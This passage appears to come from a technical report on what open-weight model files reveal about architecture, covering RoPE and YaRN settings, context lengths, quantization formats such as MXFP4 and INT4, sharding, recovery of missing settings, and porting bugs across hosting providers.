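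Other models use no position encoding (NoPE) in any of their full-attention layers and rely on recurrent layers to track token order. Recurrent layers process tokens one after another, so their results depend on order even without position encoding. Upstage's 250-billion-parameter model has 36 recurrent layers, which use Kimi Delta Attention, and 12 ordinary attention layers, with no position encoding in any of them. NVIDIA's Nemotron models take the same approach with Mamba-2 as the recurrent layers.

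A reader can't tell from the header whether a layer uses RoPE or NoPE, because neither adds tensors or changes their shapes. Domyn Edge's local and global layers have different head sizes, but a reader would still have to guess that the wider heads have no rotation. Mistral's trillion-parameter model from October 2026 repeats a pattern of three layers that use a variant of RoPE and one that uses NoPE, and all 72 layers use the same kind of attention. Without the config or code, a reader would probably have to test different patterns.

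### Position interpolation and YaRN

Models with RoPE usually perform much worse on texts longer than those they were trained on. The common explanation is that long texts produce unfamiliar rotation angles. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* accepts this but argues that it doesn't show how the extra rotation causes the failure. To explain how, the paper examines the clusters that queries and keys form, which make attention sinks possible.

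When a text is longer than the native context, only the slow pairs reach new angles. Qwen3.8-27B has a native context of 262,144 tokens, over which its slowest pair turns by 2.5 degrees. In a text four times as long, that pair would turn by 10 degrees. The fastest pair has already gone through every angle tens of thousands of times by the end of the native context.

Position interpolation, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, divides every position by a factor *s*. With *s* = 4, position 1,000,000 becomes 250,000, and every angle stays in the range the model was trained on. But this also slows the fast pairs, so the angle between neighbouring tokens falls to a quarter of what the model learned. This makes their order harder to tell, and the model usually needs some further training to adapt.

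YaRN, which Peng and colleagues introduced in the same year, slows only the pairs that need it. It first calculates how many turns each pair makes within the original context *L*:

$$T_i = \frac{L}{\lambda_i}$$

It then sets a new rotation speed for each pair:

$$\omega_i' = \gamma_i\, \omega_i + (1 - \gamma_i)\, \frac{\omega_i}{s}$$

The factor *γ* is 1 for pairs that make more than 32 turns, which keep their speed, and 0 for pairs that make less than one, which slow down by the full factor *s*. In between, *γ* rises gradually from 0 to 1. The limits of 1 and 32 are the usual defaults. For Qwen3.8-27B with *s* = 4, they divide the 32 pairs as follows:

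| Pairs | Original wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 262,144 tokens | Effect of YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 6.3 to 7,300 | 36 or more | None |
| 15–21 | 12,000 to 247,000 | 1.1 to 22 | Wavelength grows by less than four times |
| 22–31 | 408,000 to 38 million | 0.64 or fewer | Wavelength grows four times |

Finally, YaRN sharpens attention, as Inkling does. It divides the scores by a temperature *t*, where

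$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} = 0.1 \ln s + 1$$

With *s* = 4, this multiplies the scores by 1.30. Common software does this by multiplying the rotated queries and keys by 1.14 each, so in a partly rotated head like Qwen's, the unrotated numbers keep their usual scale.

In Hugging Face's current layout, the config settings for this extension would look roughly like this:

```
"rope_parameters": {
  "rope_type": "yarn",
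  "rope_theta": 10000000,
  "partial_rotary_factor": 0.25,
  "factor": 4.0,
  "original_max_position_embeddings": 262144
}
```

The "factor" is *s*, and the last field is *L*. The software calculates the temperature from *s* unless the config overrides it. The optional fields "beta_fast" and "beta_slow" replace the default limits of 32 and 1. Older configs keep the base in its own field and put the rest under "rope_scaling".

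Qwen lists the model's context as 262,144 tokens natively and up to 1,000,000 with extension, and recommends a method such as YaRN for anything beyond the native length. A compressed community release of the model on FriendliAI's site has a standard version and a long-context version. Their weights are identical, so the tensors can't be used to tell them apart. They differ only in config.json, where the long-context version sets a YaRN factor of 4, raising the limit to 1,048,576 tokens.

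Most software applies the YaRN settings to every input, so turning them on also changes how the model processes short prompts, which is a good reason to leave them off until someone needs the extra length. Other models require YaRN. DeepSeek-V3's config includes a factor of 40, and DeepSeek trained the model with it, so leaving it out would run the model with rotations it didn't learn. JetBrains' Mellum2 uses YaRN only in its full-attention layers, which makes sense because its other layers never attend more than 1,024 tokens back.

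Llama 3.1 uses a similar scheme that also slows only the slow pairs but doesn't change the temperature. Modular lists the scheme's settings as a factor, the original context length and two limits, "low_freq_factor" and "high_freq_factor". A developer can also raise the base, which slows every pair except the fastest, and then train on longer texts.

### Configured, trained and usable context lengths

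A published context length can refer to the limit in the config, the longest texts in training or the length that the developer expects to work. These often differ. The table combines figures from Raschka's gallery with Modular's Qwen3 config and Qwen's card for Qwen3-8B:

| Model | Published context lengths (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32,768 native; 40,960 in the config; 131,072 with YaRN |
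| Recursive's coding model | 262,144 in the config; 512K supported |
| 560B model based on Ling 3.0 Flash | 262,144 in the config; 1M reported |
| Aleph Alpha's 78B model | 262,144 native; 1,048,576 extrapolated |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | 128K in pretraining; 1M in fine-tuning and use |
| Domyn Edge | 1,048,576 in training; 262,144 recommended |

The config's limit can thus be too high or too low. Qwen3-8B's limit is 8,192 tokens above its native context length, so a reader who took it for the original length would set YaRN up incorrectly. Domyn recommends a quarter of the length it trained its model on, presumably because quality or speed suffers at the longest lengths. Inkling's limit is about a million tokens, but Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service offered context lengths of 64K and 256K at launch. The service may have stopped at 256K because of cost, which doesn't necessarily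 mean that the model works badly beyond that length.

Finding the usable length requires testing the model. In MiniMax's 2026 long-context tests, described earlier, the version with full attention lost nine points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the version with sliding windows lost 27. M2.5's config allows 196,608 tokens, and a developer could write the same number in either version's config. The usable length also depends on the task, since a nine-point drop might be acceptable for summarizing a report but not for finding one clause in a contract.

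Neither the config nor the tensors record how a developer trained a model to handle long texts. Yang and colleagues credit progress on long texts to both longer training texts and adjusted RoPE settings, but only the settings appear in a config. The figures for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base suggest that it was trained first on texts of up to 128K tokens and later on texts of up to a million. Its config would need only one maximum, and wouldn't show how many tokens the model was trained on at each length, where the long documents came from, or whether the RoPE base changed between stages.

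A rival could copy another model's base or YaRN factor in seconds but would have to work out the training data and schedule on its own. A stolen training checkpoint might help with the schedule, because any run settings in it would normally include the text length used at that stage of training.

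## Number formats and storage layout

Most of the size calculations so far have assumed 16-bit weights. At that size, Kimi K2.5's 1.03 trillion weights would take up about 2.05 TB, but the files Moonshot published total less than 600 GB. The difference comes from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, usually with shared scale factors. The number format is one of the easiest things to read from a weight file, but it may differ from the format the model was trained in.

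### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point format divides a number's bits into three parts. The sign bit makes the number positive or negative, the exponent picks a power of two, and the mantissa picks a point between that power and the next. With a sign *s*, an exponent field *e* and a mantissa field *m* that is *M* bits long, the value is

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-B} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{2^M}\right)$$

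where *B* is a fixed offset that allows negative powers. (The lowest exponent follows a slightly different rule, so that the format can represent zero.) For example, −0.15625 equals −1.25 × 2<sup>−3</sup>. In BF16, where *B* is 127 and the mantissa has seven bits, *s* is 1, *e* is 124 and *m* is 32.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
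| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

BF16, the usual 16-bit format for language models, has the range of FP32 but only two or three decimal digits of precision. FP4 has just eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. INT4 also uses four bits but stores integers from −8 to 7, so its values are evenly spaced.

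Typical weights are a few hundredths or smaller, so most would round to zero in FP4 or INT4. Developers therefore divide the weights into blocks and store a scale for each block. In MXFP4, 32 FP4 values share an 8-bit scale that is always a power of two (*What's MXFP4?*, 2025). NVFP4, NVIDIA's variant, uses blocks of 16 and an FP8 scale, which doesn't have to be a power of two. NVFP4 also stores a scale for the whole tensor.

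### Quantizing a block of weights

For INT4, a simple way to set a block's scale is to divide the largest magnitude in the block by 7. In a block of eight weights whose largest magnitude is 0.105, the scale is 0.105 / 7 = 0.015. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. To restore a weight, it multiplies the stored number by the scale.

For MXFP4, the usual rule is to divide the weights by the power of two that puts the largest one between 4 and 8, here 2<sup>−6</sup> (0.015625), and then round each result to the nearest FP4 value.

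| Original weight | Stored in INT4 | Restored | Stored in MXFP4 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.021 | 1 | 0.015 | 1.5 | 0.0234 |
| −0.048 | −3 | −0.045 | −3 | −0.0469 |
| 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0078 |
| 0.090 | 6 | 0.090 | 6 | 0.0938 |
| −0.033 | −2 | −0.030 | −2 | −0.0313 |
| 0.012 | 1 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.0156 |
| −0.105 | −7 | −0.105 | −6 | −0.0938 |
| 0.060 | 4 | 0.060 | 4 | 0.0625 |

INT4 rounds the smallest weight to zero. MXFP4 keeps it, because FP4 values are closer together near zero. But MXFP4 shrinks the largest weight by about a tenth, because that weight divided by the scale is −6.72 and the lowest FP4 value is −6. NVFP4 could use a scale of about 0.0176 and restore the largest weight as −0.1055, though some other weights in this block would be less accurate.

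To save the MXFP4 block, the software packs two values into each byte. NVIDIA's *modelopt.torch.quantization.qtensor.mxfp4 tensor* puts the first value in the lower half of the byte and the second in the upper half. The codes for 1.5 and −3 are 0011 and 1101, so the pair is stored as 11010011, or 211. A scale byte *e* stands for 2<sup>*e*−127</sup>, so the scale here, 2<sup>−6</sup>, is stored as 121. The header doesn't record the packing order. Software that assumed the opposite order would swap the two weights in every byte, and the model would almost certainly produce nonsense.

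### Bits per weight

If each value takes up *v* bits and *n* values share a scale of *c* bits, the average storage per weight is *v* + *c*/*n* bits:

| Format | Calculation | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | 4 + 8/32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | 4 + 8/16 | 4.5 |
| INT4 with a 16-bit scale per 32 weights | 4 + 16/32 | 4.5 |
| FP8 with a 32-bit scale per 128 × 128 weights | 8 + 32/16,384 | 8.002 |

The NVFP4 figure leaves out the tensor-level scale, which adds almost nothing in a large matrix.

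Kimi K2.5 stores its 1,014.69 billion routed expert weights in the INT4 format in the table. They take up 1,014.69 billion × 4.5 / 8 bytes, or 571 GB, and would take up 2.03 TB in BF16. The language model's other 11.7 billion weights are in BF16 and add 23 GB, for a total of 594 GB. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models* also gives 594 GB for K2 Thinking, an earlier text-only model with the same language-model dimensions.

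gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, allows a similar check. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion weights, a file size of 60.8 GiB and 4.25 bits for each MoE weight. The model has 36 layers of 128 experts, and its dimensions imply 114.66 billion weights in the expert matrices. At 4.25 bits each, with everything else at 16 bits, the total is 60.8 GiB. At 4.5 bits it would be 64.1 GiB, so the file size alone could rule out NVFP4.

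### How the header shows the format

Each format leaves a different combination of shapes and number types. The expert matrices in Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 happen to have the same dimensions, 2,048 × 7,168, so one matrix can serve for the whole comparison:

| Format | Tensor of values | Type | Tensor of scales | Type | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,048 × 7,168 | BF16 | none | | 29.4 MB |
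| FP8, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 × 7,168 | F8_E4M3 | 16 × 56 | F32 | 14.7 MB |
| INT4, as in Kimi K2.5 | 2,048 × 896 | I32 | 2,048 × 224 | BF16 | 8.3 MB |
| MXFP4 | 2,048 × 3,584 | U8 | 2,048 × 224 | U8 | 7.8 MB |
| NVFP4 | 2,048 × 3,584 | U8 | 2,048 × 448 | F8_E4M3 | 8.3 MB |

DeepSeek's format is the simplest to recognize because the header labels the values as FP8. The four-bit formats are less obvious. In K2.5's files, the type "I32" means 32-bit integers, but each integer holds eight four-bit weights. We can infer this from the hidden size because the matrix should have 7,168 columns and the tensor has 896, one-eighth as many. Dividing 7,168 by the 224 columns of the scale tensor gives the block size, 32.

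Tensor names can also show how the weights are stored. According to *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's guide to the model's code, a tensor whose name ends in "blocks" holds the packed FP4 values, and one whose name ends in "scales" holds the block scales. OpenAI adds a dimension to the packed tensor, so each block of 32 weights appears as a row of 16 bytes. An expert input matrix in gpt-oss has 2,880 columns, which become 90 blocks of 16 bytes.

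Parameter counts that ignore packing can be far too low. In *Model parameters confusion*, Hugging Face user Ujjwal-Tyagi noticed that the site listed K2.5 with 171 billion parameters, although its model card gives a trillion. The site had apparently counted each stored number as one parameter. K2.5 packs eight expert weights into each integer, so its expert weights are stored as 126.8 billion integers. Adding 31.7 billion scales and 12.2 billion unquantized weights, including about half a billion for processing images, gives a total of 170.7 billion.

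The config can also mislead. K2.5's "dtype" field is "bfloat16", even though 99% of its weights have four bits. The actual format is in a separate block of quantization settings. *Kimi K2.5 REAP50 INT4 W4A16*, a card for a cut-down version of the model, warns that this block is in an unusual place. Software that misses the block can load the packed experts without an error and then compute wrong numbers. The card also mentions 34,560 small tensors that record the original shapes of packed matrices. With three matrices per expert and 60 expert layers, that works out to 192 experts per layer in the cut-down model, half of K2.5's 384.

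### Layers at higher precision

Developers rarely quantize a whole model. K2.5's settings exclude attention, the shared experts, the dense first layer and the output head from quantization. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss-120b* lists a similar set for OpenAI's model, in which attention, the router, the embeddings and the output head stay in BF16. DeepSeek-V3 quantizes its attention matrices too, storing them in FP8, but keeps the embedding, output head, routers and normalization at higher precision.

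This makes sense for MoE models because the routed experts hold nearly all of the weights. Quantizing the rest of K2.5's language model to 4.5 bits would save at most 17 GB out of 594, and it would affect layers that process every token. Errors in the router could also send tokens to the wrong experts.

Anyone who knows K2.5's dimensions can confirm from file sizes alone which parts stay at 16 bits. Moonshot's Hugging Face page for K2.5 lists a first weight file of 995 MB, followed by many of 9.81 GB each. The dense first layer has 497.5 million weights, which take up 995 MB at 16 bits each. An expert layer takes up 9.81 GB if its routed experts use 4.5 bits per weight and its attention, router and shared expert use 16. If the shared expert also used 4.5 bits, each file would be about 9.75 GB.

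### Quantization-aware training

A developer can make a four-bit model by rounding a finished 16-bit model (post-training quantization), fine-tuning the model so that it tolerates rounding, or using low precision from the start of pretraining. All three methods can produce a file with the same names, shapes and number types, so four-bit storage doesn't mean that the developer trained the model in four bits.

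The second approach is quantization-aware training (QAT). *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) describes the common method, which inserts "fake quantization" into an ordinary floating-point model. The training software keeps a precise copy of each weight *w* but runs the model with a rounded version:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w / s)$$

Here *s* is the block's scale. Training uses the effect of a small change in *w* on the loss, but after rounding, a small change usually has no effect at all. Developers usually ignore the rounding at this step and apply the gradient for the rounded weight directly to *w*. In the INT4 example above, the weight 0.021 rounds to 1 and the model runs with 0.015. If repeated updates push the precise copy past 0.0225, it rounds to 2 and the model runs with 0.030. Further training can adjust other weights to compensate for such jumps.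 At the end, the developer saves the rounded weights and no longer needs the precise ones.

Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that quantization often hurts reasoning models because their outputs are so long. The company applied quantization-aware training (QAT) to K2 Thinking's MoE weights during post-training and reports that INT4 roughly doubled generation speed. It used the same method for K2.5, and LMSYS (2026) has since built an open version of the whole procedure. K2.5's weight files don't show that QAT was used. Their quantization settings record how to unpack the weights, and these settings could be the same if Moonshot AI had rounded the weights after training.

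A training checkpoint might show more, since it would normally include the higher-precision copy of the weights, and its run settings might list fake quantization.

### Pretraining precision

The file is even weaker evidence about pretraining, because models trained with different arithmetic can be stored in the same format. DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's original Kimi K2 both came out as FP8 files with a scale for each 128 × 128 block. DeepSeek's report describes FP8 arithmetic for most of the large matrix multiplications in pretraining. Moonshot's report describes 16-bit weights and explains that the team avoided FP8 arithmetic because of the risk to quality.

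Claims about how a model was trained and quantized are easily confused, even in OpenAI's descriptions of gpt-oss. One version of the project's README describes the models as "trained with native MXFP4 precision" in the MoE layers, while another describes them as post-trained with MXFP4 quantization, as the model card does. The second wording is probably the correction, since a revision to the README of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025), made eight days after the release, is titled "Clarify MXFP4 quantization callout".

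The hardware also suggests that OpenAI didn't pretrain gpt-oss with FP4 arithmetic. According to the model card, training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time on NVIDIA H100s, which have no FP4 arithmetic units. vLLM runs gpt-oss on the native MXFP4 units of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell processors, but on the H100 it needs a special program to unpack the weights before multiplying them. OpenAI hasn't said what precision it used for pretraining.

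Models can also be pretrained in four bits, however. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) describes how to do this and close the quality gap with BF16. Even as this becomes more common, an MXFP4 file won't by itself show that a model was pretrained in MXFP4, because the training and storage formats are chosen separately.

### Converted files

Anyone can change a model's storage format after its release. Patronus AI's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* converts Moonshot's K3 from MXFP4 to NVFP4 and reports an exact match for all 85,085,650,944 blocks. At 32 weights per block, that is 2.72 trillion weights, or about 97% of the model. The conversion can be exact because both formats use the same FP4 values, and NVFP4's FP8 scales can exactly represent MXFP4's power-of-two scales that aren't too large or too small. Each block of 32 becomes two blocks of 16 with the same scale. NVIDIA has also published an NVFP4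 version of K3, and the header of either copy would show a format that Moonshot didn't choose.

A careful reader might still work out the original format of the Patronus copy, because its scales would all be powers of two (apart from the tensor-level scale) and would come in equal pairs.

If someone converts a quantized model back to BF16, the file looks like an ordinary 16-bit file, but the values still lie on a coarse grid. A block of 32 ordinary BF16 weights usually has 31 or 32 different values. A block converted from MXFP4 can have at most 15, because FP4 has seven positive values, seven negative ones and zero. A block converted from INT4 can have at most 16, and they are evenly spaced.

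MXFP4 weights can be converted to BF16 exactly, but INT4 weights may not be. BF16 has eight significant bits, and multiplying a 16-bit scale by a whole number can require more, so rounding may change the result by up to 0.4%. This matters to people who convert models for home computers. In *Q4_0=INT4?*, one of them, ChuckMcSneed, asked whether K2 Thinking could be converted from INT4 to BF16 and then to a similar four-bit GGUF format without loss. Someone replied that it probably depends on the exact values and the software. Changes this small hardly affect whether the grid can be detected.

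Further training could hide the grid. NVIDIA recommends converting gpt-oss to BF16 before fine-tuning it, then using quantization-aware training to return it to FP4. In the intermediate BF16 version, the values might still cluster around the old grid after light fine-tuning, but perhaps show no pattern after heavy fine-tuning. So a grid is good evidence that the weights were once in a low-precision format, but weights without a grid may have been in one too.

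### Quality loss

The damage from rounding grows quickly below four bits. *QUASAR* (2026) compares several methods on five mathematics tests. The table gives the average score of one fine-tuned model, which scored 46.1 at full precision:

| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest value | 40.8 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| AWQ | 42.5 | 28.5 | 0.5 |
| GPTQ | 44.1 | 36.5 | 0.6 |

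AWQ and GPTQ are post-training methods that use sample data to reduce the effect of rounding errors. Even with GPTQ at four bits, the score on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell from 22.9 to 19.1, while the score on GSM8K, a set of much easier school mathematics problems, fell only from 91.3 to 90.6. AIME has only 30 problems, so its scores are noisy, but the pattern fits Moonshot's concern about long reasoning.

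QAT helps most at very low precision. At two bits, standard QAT scored 18.7 and the paper's own method scored 29.6, while every post-training method in the table scored below one. So if a model works well at two bits, that is good evidence that it was trained with QAT or some other form of low-precision training. Working well at four bits is much weaker evidence, because a developer using GPTQ would lose only about two points.

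Quantization seems to lower scores less on multiple-choice tests. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) quantized the experts of an MoE model that takes up 96.8 GB at 16 bits. The model's average on eight tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, fell from 72.7 to 70.9 at three bits and to 58.7 at a uniform two bits. Giving some experts more bits than others, for an average of 2.25 bits, raised the score to 65.8 and used only 1.4 GB more memory than uniform two-bit storage. If a developer did this, the header would show which experts the developer considered most sensitive, since their packed tensors would be larger.

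The developers' headline results for K2 Thinking and gpt-oss don't show how much quantization reduced quality. Moonshot reports all its benchmark results in INT4, and OpenAI ran all its evaluations in MXFP4. This is fair to users, who get the model that the developer tested. But without scores for a 16-bit version trained in the same way, an outsider can't separate the effect of rounding from everything else that affects the results.

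### Sharding and serving hardware

Developers split a large model's weights across many files, and the split can reflect the hardware they use. K2.5 has roughly one layer per file, which is mostly a matter of convenience and would suit almost any arrangement of processors.

xAI's Grok 2 is more informative. xAI's *Grok 2*, the card for a model that the company trained and used in 2024, describes the checkpoint as "TP=8". TP stands for tensor parallelism, in which several processors each hold a slice of the same matrix, compute part of the result and then combine their parts. The published files contain these slices already cut for eight processors. This is why huihui-ai's *grok-2*, a script for converting the model, has to join eight pieces of each split matrix along the right dimension before the shapes make sense. Someone who had the files for only one processor would see matrices an eighth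 of their true size and could badly underestimate the model.

Some tensors don't need to be split. The file *grok-2 / pytorch_model-00001-TP-common.safetensors* is 2.15 GB, and "TP-common" in its name suggests that all eight processors share it. Its size fits a single 16-bit matrix of 131,072 × 8,192, which could be an embedding or output head.

A standard NVIDIA server has eight processors, so the layout suggests that xAI expected each copy of Grok 2 to run on one server. It doesn't show how many servers xAI had or which processor model it used. xAI may also have prepared this layout for the public release, though it seems more likely to have reused one it already had.

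The files also suggest a higher precision than xAI recommends for running the model. A copy of xAI's model card gives 269.5 billion parameters, which take up 539 GB (502 GiB) at two bytes each. This matches the stated download size of about 500 GB. But the recommended command loads the model in FP8, and the card specifies eight processors with more than 40 GB of memory each. The weights alone would take 67 GB per processor at 16 bits, but they take 34 GB at eight bits, which leaves some room for the KV cache. A thief with only the weight files would see a 16-bit model and could overestimate the memory needed to run it by a factor of two.

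## What the tensors leave out and what it costs to recover

Someone who has a large model's named tensors and tokenizer, but no config or model code, would be missing some settings, such as the number of experts per token. Most of these settings have only a few plausible values, and recovering them mostly takes computing time. They might also not know what the software does with some of the tensors, and working out an unfamiliar operation may take original research.

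Modular makes a similar distinction in its advice to programmers who adapt models to its software. Config fields such as the hidden size and the activation function only set values in a standard calculation. Fields for experts or latent attention mean the programmer has to build new layers, and a field for an image encoder means a different overall sequence of operations.

### Settings with a few plausible values

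The table gives an illustrative list of values for five settings that the tensors may not show:

| Setting | Plausible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Head length | 64, 96, 128, 192, 256 | 5 |
| Experts per token | 1 to 16 | 16 |
| Router weights | Softmax or sigmoid, each with or without rescaling to sum to one | 4 |
| RoPE base | 10,000; 150,000; 500,000; 1 million; 5 million; 10 million | 6 |
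| Activation function | SiLU, exact GELU, approximate GELU, squared ReLU | 4 |

These values give 5 × 16 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 7,680 candidates. All of them use the same tensors, so we can choose the one that predicts ordinary text best. Training fitted the weights to one combination of settings, so any other should usually have a higher loss.

The comparison would take little compute by the standards of AI research. Running each candidate on 10,000 tokens would take 77 million tokens in total. A model with 32 billion active parameters, like Kimi K2.5, needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the comparison would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is about a sixtieth of the compute budget of the largest runs in Ant Group's main experiments on experts.

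Trying each setting separately would take only 35 tests, but this wouldn't always work. With the wrong head length, the output might be nonsense whatever the activation function, so comparing outputs wouldn't show which function was correct.

The number of candidates grows much faster if the layers can differ from each other. Mistral's 72-layer model uses position encoding in some layers and not in others. If each layer's choice were independent, there would be 2⁷² combinations (about 5 × 10²¹), far too many to test. But developers usually repeat a short pattern, and only 16 patterns repeat every four layers, including Mistral's. If a 78-layer model loops a single block of consecutive layers, the block has 3,081 possible pairs of start and end points, which is also few enough to test.

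Loss on ordinary text has two weaknesses as a test. Short passages can't reveal settings that only matter in long ones, such as Inkling's sharpening of attention, which begins at 128,000 tokens. The test also only finds the best candidate on the list, so if the developer used an activation function that isn't on it, one of the 7,680 candidates would still come first, and its loss might look reasonable.

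### Unfamiliar operations

Each attention layer in gpt-oss stores its learned attention sinks as a vector named "sinks", with one number per query head. The code in Unsloth's *Long Context gpt-oss Training* uses each number as the score of one extra token.

The shape of this vector would also fit other uses. One number per head could multiply the scores, scale the head's output or set a penalty for distance. The name mainly helps people who already know about attention sinks. OpenAI took the idea from published research, so a well-read engineer could have known to try it. If OpenAI had invented the operation in secret and given the tensor a meaningless name, the engineer would have had to think of the operation independently before testing it.

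The indexer in DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) would have been harder to work out before DeepSeek described it in September 2025. An outsider could have seen that each layer had extra matrices, but would have had to guess the scoring formula and the rule that the layer reads only the highest-scoring tokens. Even with DeepSeek's reference code, vLLM (2025) found it "non-trivial" to store the compressed keys correctly, because the quantization scheme was new.

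Other rules leave even less evidence in the tensors. The hash function for an n-gram table could be almost any function that produces row numbers in the right range, and its constants need not be stored in a tensor.

Mistral's release of Mixtral shows how quickly outsiders can get a familiar design running. On December 8, 2023, the company posted a link to an 87 GB download "with no additional context", as the programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Mixtral of experts* (2023). Mistral published a full description three days later.

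According to the newsletter Interconnects, official code for running the model also arrived on the Monday. By then, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had read the basic design from the model's metadata, including the expert settings, the four query heads that share each key, and a feed-forward width 3.5 times the hidden size. People were already trying to evaluate the model, and someone had released a fine-tuned version after two days.

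The metadata apparently included some settings, so the Mixtral case isn't a pure test of recovery from tensors. Mixtral also had no operation that was new to specialists. But the case suggests that a missing description delays people by only a few days if they already know all the parts.

### Wrong output and worse output

A wrong head length usually produces obvious gibberish, but other mistakes lower the quality of the text while leaving it fluent. The best evidence on these less obvious mistakes comes from ports, in which programmers rewrite an open model's code for other software. Programmers make mistakes in ports even though they normally have the config, a technical report and working code.

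Google's Gemma is an early example. In *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024), Daniel and Michael Han, the brothers who develop the fine-tuning software Unsloth, list eight problems they found in about a week. One was a typo in the conversation format given in Google's technical report. Another was a missing marker at the start of the text, which raised the loss during fine-tuning.

Several of the errors were tiny numerical differences. Some versions of the code used the exact GELU activation function, but Gemma needed the usual approximation. The two functions always differ by less than 0.0005. According to AI Engineer's summary of a 2024 talk by Daniel Han, the exact function is still wrong for weights trained with the approximation.

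One version also stored token positions in BF16. Between 4,096 and 8,192, BF16 can represent only multiples of 32, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192. RoPE then gave neighbouring tokens the same rotation, so the model couldn't use the rotation to tell their order.

Daniel Han found these problems by comparing five implementations. According to a post in the Hugging Face discussion *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, the fixes reduced a measure of numerical error from about 10,000 to 100, mainly on long sequences. Someone with only the tensors would have no other implementation to compare with.

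Leaving out an operation can also do little damage. Gemma 2 caps its attention scores, a step that needs no stored weights. Unsloth found that turning off the cap in the 9-billion-parameter version only "somewhat impacts the loss", but still recommends keeping it on.

Similar details caused trouble with gpt-oss in 2025. Hugging Face's transformers library didn't properly apply the model's activation limit of 7.0 when it ran the MXFP4 weights, until Unsloth and Hugging Face fixed the problem. Unsloth also noticed that PyTorch's example code for sliding windows counts the current token separately from the window, while gpt-oss includes it. Using the example unchanged would have given each token a window of 129 tokens instead of 128, probably with no visible difference in the text.

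DeepSeek made a more damaging mistake in its demonstration code for V3.2-Exp, its first model with DSA. The model needs RoPE to pair neighbouring numbers in its main attention and to pair numbers from the two halves of a vector in the indexer. The code used the neighbouring layout in both, so the indexer scored tokens incorrectly and often selected the wrong ones. The matrices have the same shapes with either layout. DeepSeek announced the correction on November 17, 2025, seven weeks after it released the model.

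Baidu Intelligent Cloud Tech Hub's *Why DeepSeek‑V3.2‑Exp Lost Performance and How a Simple RoPE Fix Restored It* gives the results before and after the correction, which changed about a dozen lines of code and none of the weights:

| Test | V3.2-Exp before | V3.2-Exp after | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 47.8 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
| RULER retrieval task at 128K tokens | 12.5% | 100% | 81.25% |

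A model that scores 47.8 still works for coding, so the mistake would have been easy to miss without a comparison. Baidu had one because it also ran the previous model, and DeepSeek had reported nearly equal scores for the two. A loss test on short passages would have given the same result for both layouts, because when a text has fewer tokens than the indexer selects, the layer reads all of them regardless of the indexer's scores.

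### Differences between hosting companies

Companies that host open-weight models provide a larger set of examples. In August 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of several hosts on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Most hosts scored 93.3%, but Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, four problems fewer than most hosts.

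Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the request for high reasoning effort, so the model always used medium. After a fix, Azure also reached 93.3%. Amazon's low score in mathematics had no public explanation at the time. Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, also cites a gap of 6.3 percentage points between Amazon and the leading hosts on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. One host scored 36.7%, but it appears to have served a heavily compressed version of the model, so its score is weak evidence of porting mistakes.

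More than a year after OpenAI released the weights and the code, customers could still get noticeably different results from the same model on different hosts. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared 15 hosts with a reference version on tool use, difficult questions and long documents. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference, three scored between 90% and 93%, Together AI scored 81% and Google Vertex scored 78%. Amazon, near the bottom in 2025, had the highest score. Scores above 100% presumably reflect noise in the tests, and some of the low scores may come from deliberate choices such as lower precision.

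Some of what a host needs isn't part of the architecture, so even perfect knowledge of a model's layers isn't enough to run it correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Kimi K2, when first run on vLLM, made 218 valid tool calls in a test of 4,000 requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. The causes were in the template that formats conversations, the way vLLM used it, and the code that reads the model's tool calls. Fixing the template problems raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user hadn't offered, which Moonshot's service blocks with a separate program.

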